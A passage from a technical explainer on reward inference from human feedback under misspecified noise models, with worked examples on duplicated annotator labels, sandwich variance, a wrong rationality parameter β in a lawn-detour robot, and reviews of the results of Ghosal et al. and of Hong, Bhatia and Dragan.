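The duplicated file has one pair and the fitted probability is correct, so D is p(1 − p), or about 0.197 per row. Each annotator contributes a block of ten identical rows, which pushes the estimate by 10(y − p). The variance of that push is 100·p(1 − p), or 10·p(1 − p) per row, so V is ten times D. The sandwich variance is then ten times the posterior variance, and the interval is too narrow by a factor of √10, or 3.16. It extends only 0.62 real standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, so with many annotators a nominal 95% interval covers the true difference about 46% of the time.

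| Copies of each answer | Interval too narrow by a factor of | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 46% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 16% |

Rows copied from one another are not independent, but the theorem still applies if each annotator's block counts as a single observation. The noise model then gives a block of ten identical answers probability p¹⁰ instead of p, but the best-fitting p is still the true share. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, also prove a version that doesn't require independent observations. It requires the total gradient, divided by √n, to stay bounded in probability, which holds here because each annotator affects only ten rows.

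Hiring more annotators narrows the interval but leaves its coverage at 46%. The estimate still converges on the right difference. The harm is greatest when the answers are close in quality. If they are equally good, the interval excludes zero in about half of datasets instead of one in twenty, so the engineer will often wrongly conclude that one is better.

Few files consist entirely of exact copies, but people's answers to similar questions are often correlated. Suppose each annotator makes ten comparisons, none of them copied, with the same difference in reward, and any two answers by one person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of that person's total is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be if the answers were independent, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that assumes independence falls to about 76%.

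The engineer can't detect this fault from the win counts, since 1,000 separate annotators could have produced the same 730 and 270. The engineer needs to know who gave each answer, and can then sum each annotator's gradients before squaring them. This gives an estimate of V that allows for the repetition.

### The same calculation for the three answers

The cause of the misfit in the three-answer example was uneven attention, with every choice independent. Its D and V come from these figures:

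| Pair | Real probability | Fitted probability | Entry in D | Entry in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 46.9% | 0.249 | 0.257 |
| A beats C | 59.9% | 72.8% | 0.198 | 0.257 |
| B beats C | 88.1% | 75.2% | 0.187 | 0.122 |

Judges are less predictable than the fit implies when they compare A with C, and more predictable when they compare B with C. For A's estimated lead over B, the two errors nearly cancel. The variance of that lead is

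3 × (8.39 × the A–B entry + 1.98 × the A–C entry + 2.22 × the B–C entry) / n,

where each coefficient is the square of how far a surprising result in that pair moves the estimate. The entries in D reproduce the earlier posterior variance (8.69/n), and those in V give a sandwich variance of 8.81/n. The two standard deviations differ by less than 1%.

| Difference in reward | True value | Value the fit approaches | Posterior variance × n | Sandwich variance × n | Coverage of the value the fit approaches |
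|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −0.12 | 8.69 | 8.81 | 94.8% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.98 | 9.84 | 11.11 | 93.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 1.11 | 10.10 | 8.56 | 96.7% |

The posterior is slightly too narrow for one difference and slightly too wide for another. For A's lead, which decides the ranking, its width is almost exactly right, but it concentrates around the wrong value, −0.12. At any large number of comparisons, the 95% interval for A's lead contains −0.12 in about 95% of datasets. The interval includes positive values in 85% of datasets at 500 comparisons, in 17% at 5,000, and in about one dataset in 20,000 at 20,000 comparisons.

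These figures assume that the pair for each comparison is chosen at random. If the engineer instead gives each pair exactly a third of the comparisons, the number per pair no longer varies by chance, and the sampling variance of A's lead drops to 8.17/n. The posterior is then about 3% too wide, but it can still put B first.

Kleijn and van der Vaart describe misspecified credible sets as "correctly centered" with possibly the wrong width. This is accurate for the KL-closest parameter, which is the target of their theorem, but a reader who takes it to mean centred on the true reward would be badly misled here. Their example shows that the width can be wrong in either direction. They fit a normal distribution with variance 1 to data with variance σ², so the interval is too narrow by a factor of σ if σ is above 1 and too wide if it is below. Coverage is 46% when σ² = 10, as with the tenfold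 labels, and almost 100% when σ² = 0.1.

### A prior that excludes the true reward

The smoothness conditions are hard to check in some models, but they can be weakened when the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it has no dips between its high points. This holds for a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option and for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as length and accuracy, but generally not when a neural network computes the reward. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves the normal approximation for concave log-likelihoods and log-concave priors. The result requires the average log-likelihood to have a second derivative near the best parameter, but each observation's log-likelihood doesn't have to be smooth.

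In Brunel's theorem, "misspecified" means that the data come from a member of the model family to which the prior gives zero probability. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the three-answer case, because no Bradley–Terry scores produce those judges' choices. The proof for a best parameter inside the allowed range relies mainly on convexity and the central limit theorem, so it may well extend to such data, but Brunel does not state that extension.

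Suppose the kitchen robot's owner values tea 2 above coffee and picks it 88.1% of the time. The robot uses the right Boltzmann model, but its designer gave it a uniform prior that only allows differences between −1 and 1, which excludes the true value. The closest allowed value is 1, where the model predicts tea 73.1% of the time. The log-likelihood is still rising there, with a slope of 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150 per choice, so the posterior concentrates near 1. Its shape is exponential instead of normal, and its average distance from 1 after n choices is about 1/(0.150·n).

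After 1,000 choices, 95% of the posterior lies between 0.98 and 1. With an unrestricted flat prior, the 95% interval would be about 19 times as wide, running from about 1.81 to 2.19. Four times as much data makes the wrong posterior four times narrower, while a normal posterior would become only twice as narrow. In this case the posterior's extreme certainty comes from the cap, and the robot's designer could detect the problem by comparing the predicted share of tea with the actual share.

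### What a wrong width costs

A wrong posterior width doesn't affect some decisions. If a system shows people the answer with the higher estimated reward, it chooses the same answer with the tenfold file as with the clean one. Under squared-error loss, the best estimate is the posterior mean, and repeating the labels hardly changes it when the prior is flat and there is plenty of data.

The posterior's width matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on getting the better answer, measured on the same scale as the reward, and a unit of overspending costs it nine times as much as a unit of underspending. The best amount to spend is then the posterior's 10th percentile. In the example with 73 votes out of 100, that is 0.71 for the clean file and 0.90 for the duplicated file. Over many datasets, using duplicated files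 instead of clean ones would raise the company's average loss by about 53%.

*Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) proves a general result of this kind. When a machine makes decisions about the KL-closest parameter, it generally has lower average loss in large samples if it replaces its posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. Müller also gives an algorithm for models with so many secondary parameters that maximising the likelihood is impractical.

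In the duplicated-file example, this replacement would repair nearly all the damage if an engineer estimated V from each annotator's total. In the three-answer example, it does almost nothing. At 20,000 comparisons, it raises the posterior probability that A is better than B from about 2 in a billion to about 3 in a billion. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) repeats White's warning about the KL-closest value for econometrics, where sandwich standard errors are now widely used.

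### Two meanings of "overconfident"

People often call a misspecified posterior overconfident, and the word covers two faults that need different repairs. The error in an estimated reward can be split as follows:

estimate − true reward = (KL-closest reward − true reward) + (estimate − KL-closest reward).

The difference between the KL-closest reward and the true one is a fixed bias. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, and the sandwich covariance measures only that. In the duplicated file the bias is zero and the posterior understates the sampling error, so "overconfident" is exactly the right word. In the three-answer case the posterior states the sampling error almost perfectly, and the trouble is a bias of −1.12 in A's lead on the original reward scale. (Part of that is only a change of scale, but no change of scale can turn a lead for A into a lead for B.)

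Widening the three-answer posterior by a fixed factor would only delay the mistake. A posterior √10 times wider needs ten times as many comparisons to become equally sure that B is best, and it still gets there. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poor choice of prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows. More data generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong likelihood. (A prior like the robot's cap is an exception, since its influence does not fade.)

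An outsider may find it hard to tell which fault is present. Koers and colleagues studied this problem because of a dispute in astronomy, where published estimates of the universe's expansion rate have error bars that do not overlap. They wanted to know whether such a conflict comes from the different models or from statistical error. In the simplified models they analyse, a normal distribution replaces a more complicated one but keeps its exact mean and covariance. They prove that the KL-closest parameter is then the true one, so in large samples only the posterior's width can be wrong. A noise model with the wrong form can therefore still lead to the right reward.

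The same mistake in human labels can be either shared sampling error or bias. Suppose all 100 annotators read one misleading web page before judging the answers. If another group would have read a different page, and the pages' slants average out across groups, the page causes shared sampling error, and the posterior is too narrow because it was computed as if the 100 linked answers were independent. If every group would have read the same page, it causes a bias that adding annotators doesn't remove. A second batch of labels from people recruited separately can help distinguish these cases, since batches that disagree by much more than their posteriors would predict suggest shared sampling error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two batches of judges who all overlook the same flaw will also agree.

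## A detour round a lawn and the wrong noise level

A machine that assumes the wrong β can also infer the wrong reward, even when every choice is independent and the Boltzmann curve has the right shape. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each comparison, but a single fixed β is enough to show the problem.

### Why a wrong β can be harmless

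If the inferred rewards can take any size, a wrong β only rescales them. When a person's β is 0.25 and the machine assumes 1, its posterior concentrates on a quarter of each true reward, so the rewards keep their order. The same holds for demonstrations, because dividing every reward by four also divides every long-run value by four.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks policies correctly, but a model that is wrong in any other way and can still fit the data gets the order wrong for at least some rewards. They first prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if three kinds of change turn one into the other: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, and potential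 shaping, which gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. The last two changes don't affect Boltzmann choices. Rescaling alters them exactly as a different β would, so using the wrong β does not change the recovered order.

The discount rate sets how much less a later reward counts. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, but even a slight error in the discount rate removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. Closeness here has to ignore scale, so in their longer 2024 work, Skalse and Abate divide each reward by its own size before measuring the distance between two rewards. They prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

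### A known cost fixes the scale

Suppose someone walking to work can cross a lawn or take a path round it, which takes 2 minutes longer. They dislike crossing the lawn as much as 6 minutes' walking, so the path is better by the equivalent of 4 minutes. With rewards measured in minutes, their β is 0.25. They take the path with probability σ(0.25 × 4), or 73.1%, and cross the lawn on the other days.

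A robot that will run errands for this person watches the choices. It knows what a minute costs and has to infer w, the cost of crossing the lawn. Its noise model has the right form:

P(path) = σ(β × (w − 2)).

But the robot assumes that β is 1. To match 73.1%, β × (w − 2) must equal 1, so the posterior concentrates on a cost of 3 minutes instead of 6. After 400 choices, with a flat prior, its standard deviation is 0.11 minutes and its 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2. With β fixed at 1, the choices favour a cost of 3 over a cost of 4 by about 220 trillion to 1. If the robot then faces a 4-minute detour round the same lawn, it crosses the lawn instead, even though the person dislikes that as much as losing 6 minutes.

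The robot can't detect the error from the choices, because its model predicts the 73.1% exactly. The posterior's width also matches how much the estimate would vary between datasets, which is about 0.11 around 3. With the right β, the interval would be four times as wide, running from 5.1 to 6.9. The robot's interval is narrower because it assumes a more careful person and so overestimates how much information each choice carries.

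For a detour of d minutes, the posterior settles on

d + (true β / assumed β) × (w − d).

The error is therefore the relative error in β times the true difference in value, which here is 0.75 × 4 = 3 minutes. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies how a planner can get honest comparisons from several people. Its error bound includes the same term for people whose β the planner has to estimate.

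The robot would choose better if it did not know the penalty per minute and saw detours of several lengths. It would then infer penalties of 0.25 per minute and 1.5 for crossing the lawn. Both are a quarter of their true size, but crossing the lawn is still as bad as 6 extra minutes, so the robot would correctly take the 4-minute detour. When the robot already knows the penalty per minute, it can't scale both penalties down together, so the whole error falls on the lawn.

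### Choosing which detours to watch

When the assumed β is too high, the inferred cost moves towards the length of the detour. A 2-minute detour lowers it to 3, and a 10-minute detour would raise it to 9. If half the detours take 4 minutes and half take 8, the two errors cancel. The person takes the path 62% of the time when the detour is 4 minutes and 38% of the time when it is 8, so by symmetry the best-fitting cost is 6 for any positive β the robot assumes.

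The robot's posterior is still too narrow, however. After 200 choices at each length, its standard deviation is 0.15 minutes, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.23, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 81% of the time. This time the problem can be detected from the data, because the robot expects the person to take the path 88% of the time at one length and 12% at the other, and the observed rates differ.

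An engineer can't deliberately centre the detours on the lawn's true cost, because nobody knows it yet. But a robot could keep choosing detours whose length equals its current estimate of that cost. It would then predict that the person takes the path half the time, whatever β it assumes. If the person takes the path more often than that, the estimate rises, and it stops drifting only at 6.

Detours of different lengths also let the robot fit β. The log odds of taking the path are β × w − β × d, a straight line in d. If the log odds are 1 at 2 minutes and 0.5 at 4 minutes, the line falls by 0.25 per minute, which gives β, and would reach zero at 6 minutes, which gives the lawn's cost, w. With 200 choices at each of these lengths, the standard deviation of the inferred cost is about 1.3 minutes, because the robot must extrapolate from 4 minutes to 6. Using detours of 2 and 10 minutes instead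 reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 minutes, the same as with 400 choices at 2 minutes and β known.

If every detour took 2 minutes, no amount of data would identify β, because a β of 1 with a cost of 3, a β of 0.25 with a cost of 6, and a β of 0.1 with a cost of 12 all predict the same choices. A robot that treated β as unknown would then correctly keep a wide posterior.

### Three propositions about high and low β

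Ghosal and colleagues advise engineers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions, some of which hold up better than others.

According to Proposition 1, if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β, so a low value does no damage. The proof has a gap. The person's choice is the best option under the true reward, but that does not mean the true reward gives this choice the highest likelihood of any reward. Someone who always took the 2-minute path because the lawn carried a 6-minute penalty would be making no mistakes, but at any positive, finite β the Boltzmann model gives the path a higher probability if the penalty is 12 minutes. The proposition needs the extra condition that no other candidate reward favours the person's choices by a wider margin.

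According to Proposition 2, the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers the two extremes. At β = 0 every choice is equally likely under every reward, so the posterior equals the prior. As β goes to infinity, the posterior keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was the best one. Between these extremes, the claim holds for the lawn, where the standard deviation after 400 choices is 0.113 divided by the assumed β. But when a robot combines many choices, its confidence can fall as β rises and then grow again in favour of a different reward. For the kitchen robot whose owner picked tea 73 times out of 100, β = 1 gave odds of 59,000 to 1 that tea was worth 1 more than coffee. At β = 2.16 the odds are about even, because the 27 choices of coffee count so heavily against that reward. At β = 3 they are about 15 million to 1 in favour of the two drinks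 being worth the same.

Proposition 3 is sound, and it explains the lawn result. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the value lost), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the penalty for crossing the lawn is 6, the probability of a crossing is 27% at β = 0.25 but only 1.8% at β = 1. The person, whose actual β is 0.25, crosses about 108 times in 400, and a robot that assumes β = 1 treats each of these ordinary lapses as strong evidence that the penalty is smaller.

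### Tests with simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues ran their main simulations in 10 × 10 grid worlds whose tiles each have one of four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. The unknown reward assigns a number to each colour, and the four numbers always form a vector of length 1. They fixed the length for simplicity, but this matters a great deal because a reward of fixed length cannot shrink to compensate for a wrong β.

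The machine computed a posterior over 1,000 candidate rewards from five pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. It then followed the best policy for the average reward under the posterior. Regret was 0 if this policy did as well as the best one for the true reward, and 1 if it did no better than random movement.

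One version of the machine assumed a default of β = 1, and another knew the true value. A third fitted β in advance from 20 answers about four rewards that it already knew, and its estimates were accurate to about 0.05 on average. When the simulated people were very noisy, so that β = 1 was far too high, the fitted version had much lower regret than the default version and did about as well as the one that knew β. When the default was too low, it barely increased regret.

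The inferred reward values did become less accurate when β was too low, though. Ghosal and colleagues explain that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged while moving the values far from the true ones. A low β can also have this effect by leaving the posterior spread over many directions, because the average of vectors of length 1 that point in different directions is shorter than 1, even if it points the right way. A robot that only needs a good policy may not be affected, but one that weighs the inferred reward against another known penalty would be.

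In the next simulations, people had systematic biases. They chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but used distorted long-run values. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia but made no difference under optimism. With myopic people, lowering the default β to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and fitted versions, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. With a mixture of myopia and a tendency to fixate on extreme rewards, average regret was 0.37 for the default version, 0.11 for the fitted version and 0.05 for a machine with a correct model of the biases, with standard errors of about 0.1.

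To find out why fitting β helped with only some biases, the team worked out what value fitting would give with unlimited data. Under myopia, the fitted β was nearly the same for every true reward, so a value calibrated on known rewards carried over to an unknown one. Under optimism, the fitted β varied more. Under very strong optimism or pessimism, no candidate reward came close to predicting the person's behaviour.

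A good fit did not guarantee the right reward either. With extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), the fitted β barely changed from one reward to another, and the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions was close to zero. Yet the machine that used the fitted β had higher regret than one that modelled the myopia, because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well and the true one could not be identified from the demonstrations.

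### Which question to ask

A machine that can choose its questions uses β twice, first to decide what to ask and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had the machine ask whatever it expected to shift its posterior most, measured by KL divergence. A demonstration, in which the person picks from every possible course of action, revealed more than a comparison when β was high. When β was low, comparisons revealed more, even though the person was equally noisy in both.

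The team built a small example to explain this. Choosing most of the options in it reveals little about the reward, and a very noisy demonstrator picks among all of them almost at random, so the demonstration is usually uninformative. A comparison can offer just two options that the candidate rewards score very differently. But the machine has to guess which difference to ask about, and with many possible differences it will often ask about one the person is indifferent to.

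Whether the right β matters more for choosing questions or for interpreting the answers depends on the setting. In one simulation the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default assumed 1 for all three. The right β mattered most for choosing questions, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the default of 10 was too high for every type, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The machine mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, and the right β mattered more for interpreting them.

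### Seven people and a slippery interface

Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person received five reward functions in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

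To test each reward, the team fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β gave significantly better results than setting it to 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the machine chose between the two kinds of question (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

The evidence is weaker than the smallest p-value implies. The study's error bars treat its 35 trials as independent observations, although each person supplied five of them. If the significance tests did the same, they could overstate the evidence, just as duplicated labels do. The study also calibrated β by telling people which reward to pursue, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult elsewhere. A machine could instead infer β while interacting with the person, but it would then have to distinguish noise from reward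 using the same choices.

### How the loss grows with the error

An approximate β may be good enough, because the loss from a small error is very small. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. They score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes a noisy expert's behaviour optimal. A wrong β again amounts to a rescaled reward. Rescaling has a cost here, though, because the size of the reward determines how random the learner's policy is. They show that the expert's loss from a wrong β is at most

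(true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant that depends on the reward and the environments.

When this ratio is off by 20%, the bound is four times as large as when it is off by 10%. Up to a constant factor, the learner's own loss is at most this bound plus an estimation error. More demonstrations shrink the estimation error but do not remove the part that comes from β. The guarantee holds only for errors small enough to keep the rescaled reward near the true one.

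The lawn robot's loss follows the same rule, even though its objective has no bonus for randomness. Suppose the detours it meets are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes. It decides wrongly whenever a detour's length falls between its inferred cost and the true cost of 6. A larger error in the inferred cost makes wrong decisions more frequent and increases the loss from each, so the average loss grows with the square of the error. With β = 1, the robot decides wrongly on 30% of its trips and loses 0.45 minutes per trip on average. If it had assumed β = 0.275, which is 10% too high, the average loss would be less than half a second.

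### When a low β is safe

The square in this formula makes underestimating β look dangerous. Halving β doubles the ratio of true to assumed β, which is then off by 1, while doubling β halves the ratio, which is then off by only 0.5. For the robot that watched 400 choices with a 2-minute detour, the results are:

| Assumed β | Inferred cost of the lawn (true cost 6) | 95% interval | Average loss per trip |
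|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 10 minutes | 8.2 to 11.8 | 0.80 minutes |
| 0.25 (true value) | 6 minutes | 5.1 to 6.9 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 minutes | 3.6 to 4.4 | 0.20 minutes |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.45 minutes |

Assuming half the true β causes four times as much loss as assuming double. With the low value, the robot would take a 9-minute detour to avoid a lawn that is worth only a 6-minute one, and its posterior interval excludes the true value. The low β does give a wider posterior. After 400 choices, assuming too low a β can put the true value at most about 8.9 standard deviations from the centre, while assuming too high a β can put it any number away. But this limit grows with the square root of the number of choices.

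A low β does not reliably keep the robot off the lawn either. If the robot had watched 10-minute detours instead and still assumed a β of 0.125, it would have estimated the penalty for crossing the lawn at 2 minutes, and it would have crossed to save 3 minutes.

Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β in grid worlds with four kinds of simulated expert, from nearly random to nearly optimal. They tried all four values of β on each kind, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured how much less probability the learner gave to the truly best action than the expert did. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. The effect of a wrong β depended on both the size of the error and the amount of data, and overall a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate.

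Small amounts of data and informative priors can explain why low values of β did well in these tests. Suppose the lawn robot starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 10 minutes for the penalty for crossing the lawn, and sees only five choices, four for the 2-minute path and one across the lawn. If it assumes β = 1, its average estimate of the penalty is 3.8 minutes, and it wrongly crosses when the detour takes 4 minutes. If it assumes β = 0.05, a fifth of the true value, its average estimate is 5.5 minutes, which leads to the right decision. But most of that estimate comes from the prior, which has an average of 5. If the robot sees 400 choices and still assumes β = 0.05, its average estimate rises to 9.6, close to the 10-minute limit.

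The prior also limits the error in the published experiments. When β is too low, a machine must infer larger rewards to explain the same choices. The grid worlds of Ghosal and colleagues fix the length of the reward vector, which rules out larger rewards. The bell-shaped prior of Bajgar and colleagues makes them improbable until there is enough data to outweigh it. The lawn robot's prior, which runs from 0 to 20 minutes, limits the error much less. With β = 0.05 and the same five choices, the robot's average estimate is 11.6 minutes, almost twice the true value.

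## Lunar Lander players and how far the inferred reward can stray

The lawn robot lost almost nothing when its β was 10% too high. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem that suggests a noise model with nearly correct predictions does not always lead to nearly the correct reward, and another that gives conditions under which it does. Both theorems are about the maximum likelihood estimate, which normally has the same limit as the posterior.

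### A person designed to fit the data

The negative theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. In the example that Hong and colleagues give, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, which could be the setting of a dimmer switch. Their taste depends on one unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r(a) = a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ).

The person prefers low settings if θ is close to 0 and high settings if it is close to 1. A machine with a Boltzmann model and β = 1 observes a single choice, 0.99. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, but the formula then gives a reward of 0 for every θ.) A choice of 0.99 is about 2.7 times as probable if θ is near 1 as if it is near 0, so the machine's best estimate of θ is close to 1.

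Now suppose that people with θ near 0 follow the Boltzmann rule except inside a window one trillionth wide around 0.99, where their probability of choosing is a billion times higher than the rule predicts. About one in 1,700 of their choices lands in the window. The KL divergence between their behaviour and the machine's model is 0.012 nats, and a narrower window would make it smaller. Yet a machine whose model included this exception would infer from the same choice that θ is near 0, so the first machine's estimate is wrong by almost the whole range.

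The general proof puts a window of this kind around every action in the dataset, with narrower windows when there are more actions. The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. The argument supports only a quarter of that squared distance, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half the range from the truth, but this is still a very large error.

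This result is less alarming than it looks, because the proof starts with the data and then constructs a person to fit them. The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most probable one, but with continuous actions, the action with the highest probability density can still be one the person hardly ever takes. Nearly all new choices by the same person would fall outside the window, and enough of them would move the machine's estimate close to 0, the correct value. The theorem therefore does not describe a posterior that concentrates on a distant reward as data grows. It also doesn't cover choices between two options, where picking one option far more often than the model predicts requires a large divergence.

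Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice. They point to a similar split in research on Bayesian inference. Houman Owhadi and colleagues showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Björn Sprungk found that inference is stable when similarity is measured differently.

### How curvature limits the error

The positive theorem puts a ceiling on the average squared error:

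average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The divergence measures how much the person's real choices differ from those the noise model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood. If c is large, the fit gets worse quickly as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one in any direction. If c is close to zero, very different rewards can fit almost equally well, and a small fault in the noise model can move the best fit a long way. Hong and colleagues require c to be positive, a condition they call strong log-concavity.

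With unlimited data, the proof takes three lines:

(c/2) × (inferred − true)² ≤ average log-likelihood of the inferred reward − average log-likelihood of the true reward

= KL(real choices ‖ prediction from the true reward) − KL(real choices ‖ prediction from the inferred reward)

≤ KL(real choices ‖ prediction from the true reward).

The first line holds because the log-likelihood is flat at the inferred reward and curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The last line holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Hong and colleagues use a longer proof meant to cover finite datasets as well. One of its steps treats an average log ratio as a KL divergence even though the data came from a different reward, so the shorter proof is safer.

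The lawn robot shows how much the bound is worth. Suppose the cost of crossing the lawn must lie between 0 and 10 minutes, the true cost is 6, the person's β is 0.25 and the detour takes 2 minutes:

| Assumed β | KL divergence at the true cost | Smallest curvature c | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.00097 | 0.0068 | 0.53 minutes | 0.36 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.0044 | 6.1 minutes | 2 minutes |
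| 1 | 0.51 | 0.00034 | 55 minutes | 3 minutes |

The bound is quite informative when β is 10% too high but useless when β is four times too high, since no error can exceed 10 minutes. It loosens because the divergence grows and the curvature shrinks. The curvature shrinks because a robot that assumes β = 1 expects almost no crossings at a cost of 8, 9 or 10, so its predictions are nearly the same for all three. Because the bound is on the squared error, an engineer needs to reduce the divergence to a hundredth to guarantee a tenth of the error.

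The posterior can be far too confident even when its error is guaranteed to be small. With β at 0.275, the lawn robot's estimate approaches 5.64 minutes, while the true value is 6. After 400 choices, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the true value is within one standard deviation of 5.64. After 40,000 choices, the standard deviation is 0.041, and the true value is almost nine standard deviations away.

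### Where the curvature runs out

Logistic choice models satisfy strong log-concavity only if the rewards have a limited range, because their likelihood flattens out at extreme values. Taken literally, the condition also fails for a comparison between A and B when C's score is unknown, since that comparison carries no information about C. But the proof only requires the curvature to be positive on average, so the comparisons only have to link all the options. Even then, two rewards within the distance limit can rank the options differently, as the three answers show.

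A more serious failure occurs when an action is attractive for two separate ranges of rewards. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where θ runs from 0 to 10 and moving up from the centre is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The weight of moving up is exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), which is the same at θ = 2 and θ = 8. If other evidence does not clearly separate these two values, a slight error in the noise model can determine which fits better, and the inferred reward can jump from one to the other. Rewards computed by neural networks are generally not guaranteed to avoid such double peaks in an action's weight.

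### Grid worlds and ten players

The experiments test whether ordinary human biases behave like the quirk at 0.99 or more like the small error in β. Hong and colleagues first built three 8 × 4 grid worlds, each with a goal worth θ, some lava and a waypoint worth 1. The lava and the waypoint both trap whoever enters them, and every move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The machine had to infer θ from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4, and the true value was 3.

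The researchers inferred the reward by assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator who understood the world correctly. In one set of simulations, the demonstrators instead underestimated the chance of a slip, so they preferred the dangerous route to the goal over a safe waypoint nearby. In the other set, they were myopic and preferred the waypoint. The researchers increased each bias step by step. The error in θ grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and no small divergence came with a large error.

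The team then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position. For the noise model, they trained a near-optimal player by reinforcement learning. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others were beginners whose training the team had cut short. The pattern was the same as in the grid worlds.

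For the last experiment, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the true demonstrator. They then gave the machine a series of noise models that acted like the network with probability α and like the near-optimal player otherwise. As α rose, the divergence and the error in the inferred reward both fell.

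This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing in more of the true behaviour always brings the model closer to it, whereas a researcher improving a noise model in practice may fix one fault and introduce another. The imitation also blends ten people's habits, so it may not resemble any one of them. In both games only one number was unknown, so an error in one part of the reward could not distort another. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 simulation study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human biases sometimes led to large errors in the reward and better models reduced them.

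Hong and colleagues' experiments give some indication of where a posterior would end up, but not of how wide it would be. In the grid worlds, they computed exactly how often the demonstrator would visit each square and take each action, instead of drawing a sample. The inferred θ is therefore the KL-closest of the 64 candidates, and a posterior over them would concentrate on it. The Lunar Lander experiments are less exact because they used ten sampled datasets of 10,000 observations each. Hong and colleagues never computed a posterior; they chose maximum likelihood because it works better than Bayesian methods in complex environments. Their theory also defines the true reward as the one that best fits the same data under the correct noise model. This removes ordinary sampling error from the analysis, which a posterior's width is supposed to represent.

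### Guarantees for every possible reward

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they require a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward. A wrong β meets this requirement, since it only rescales the reward. For other small errors in the noise model, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to behaviour that is far apart. The Boltzmann model fails this condition, as does every other noise model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

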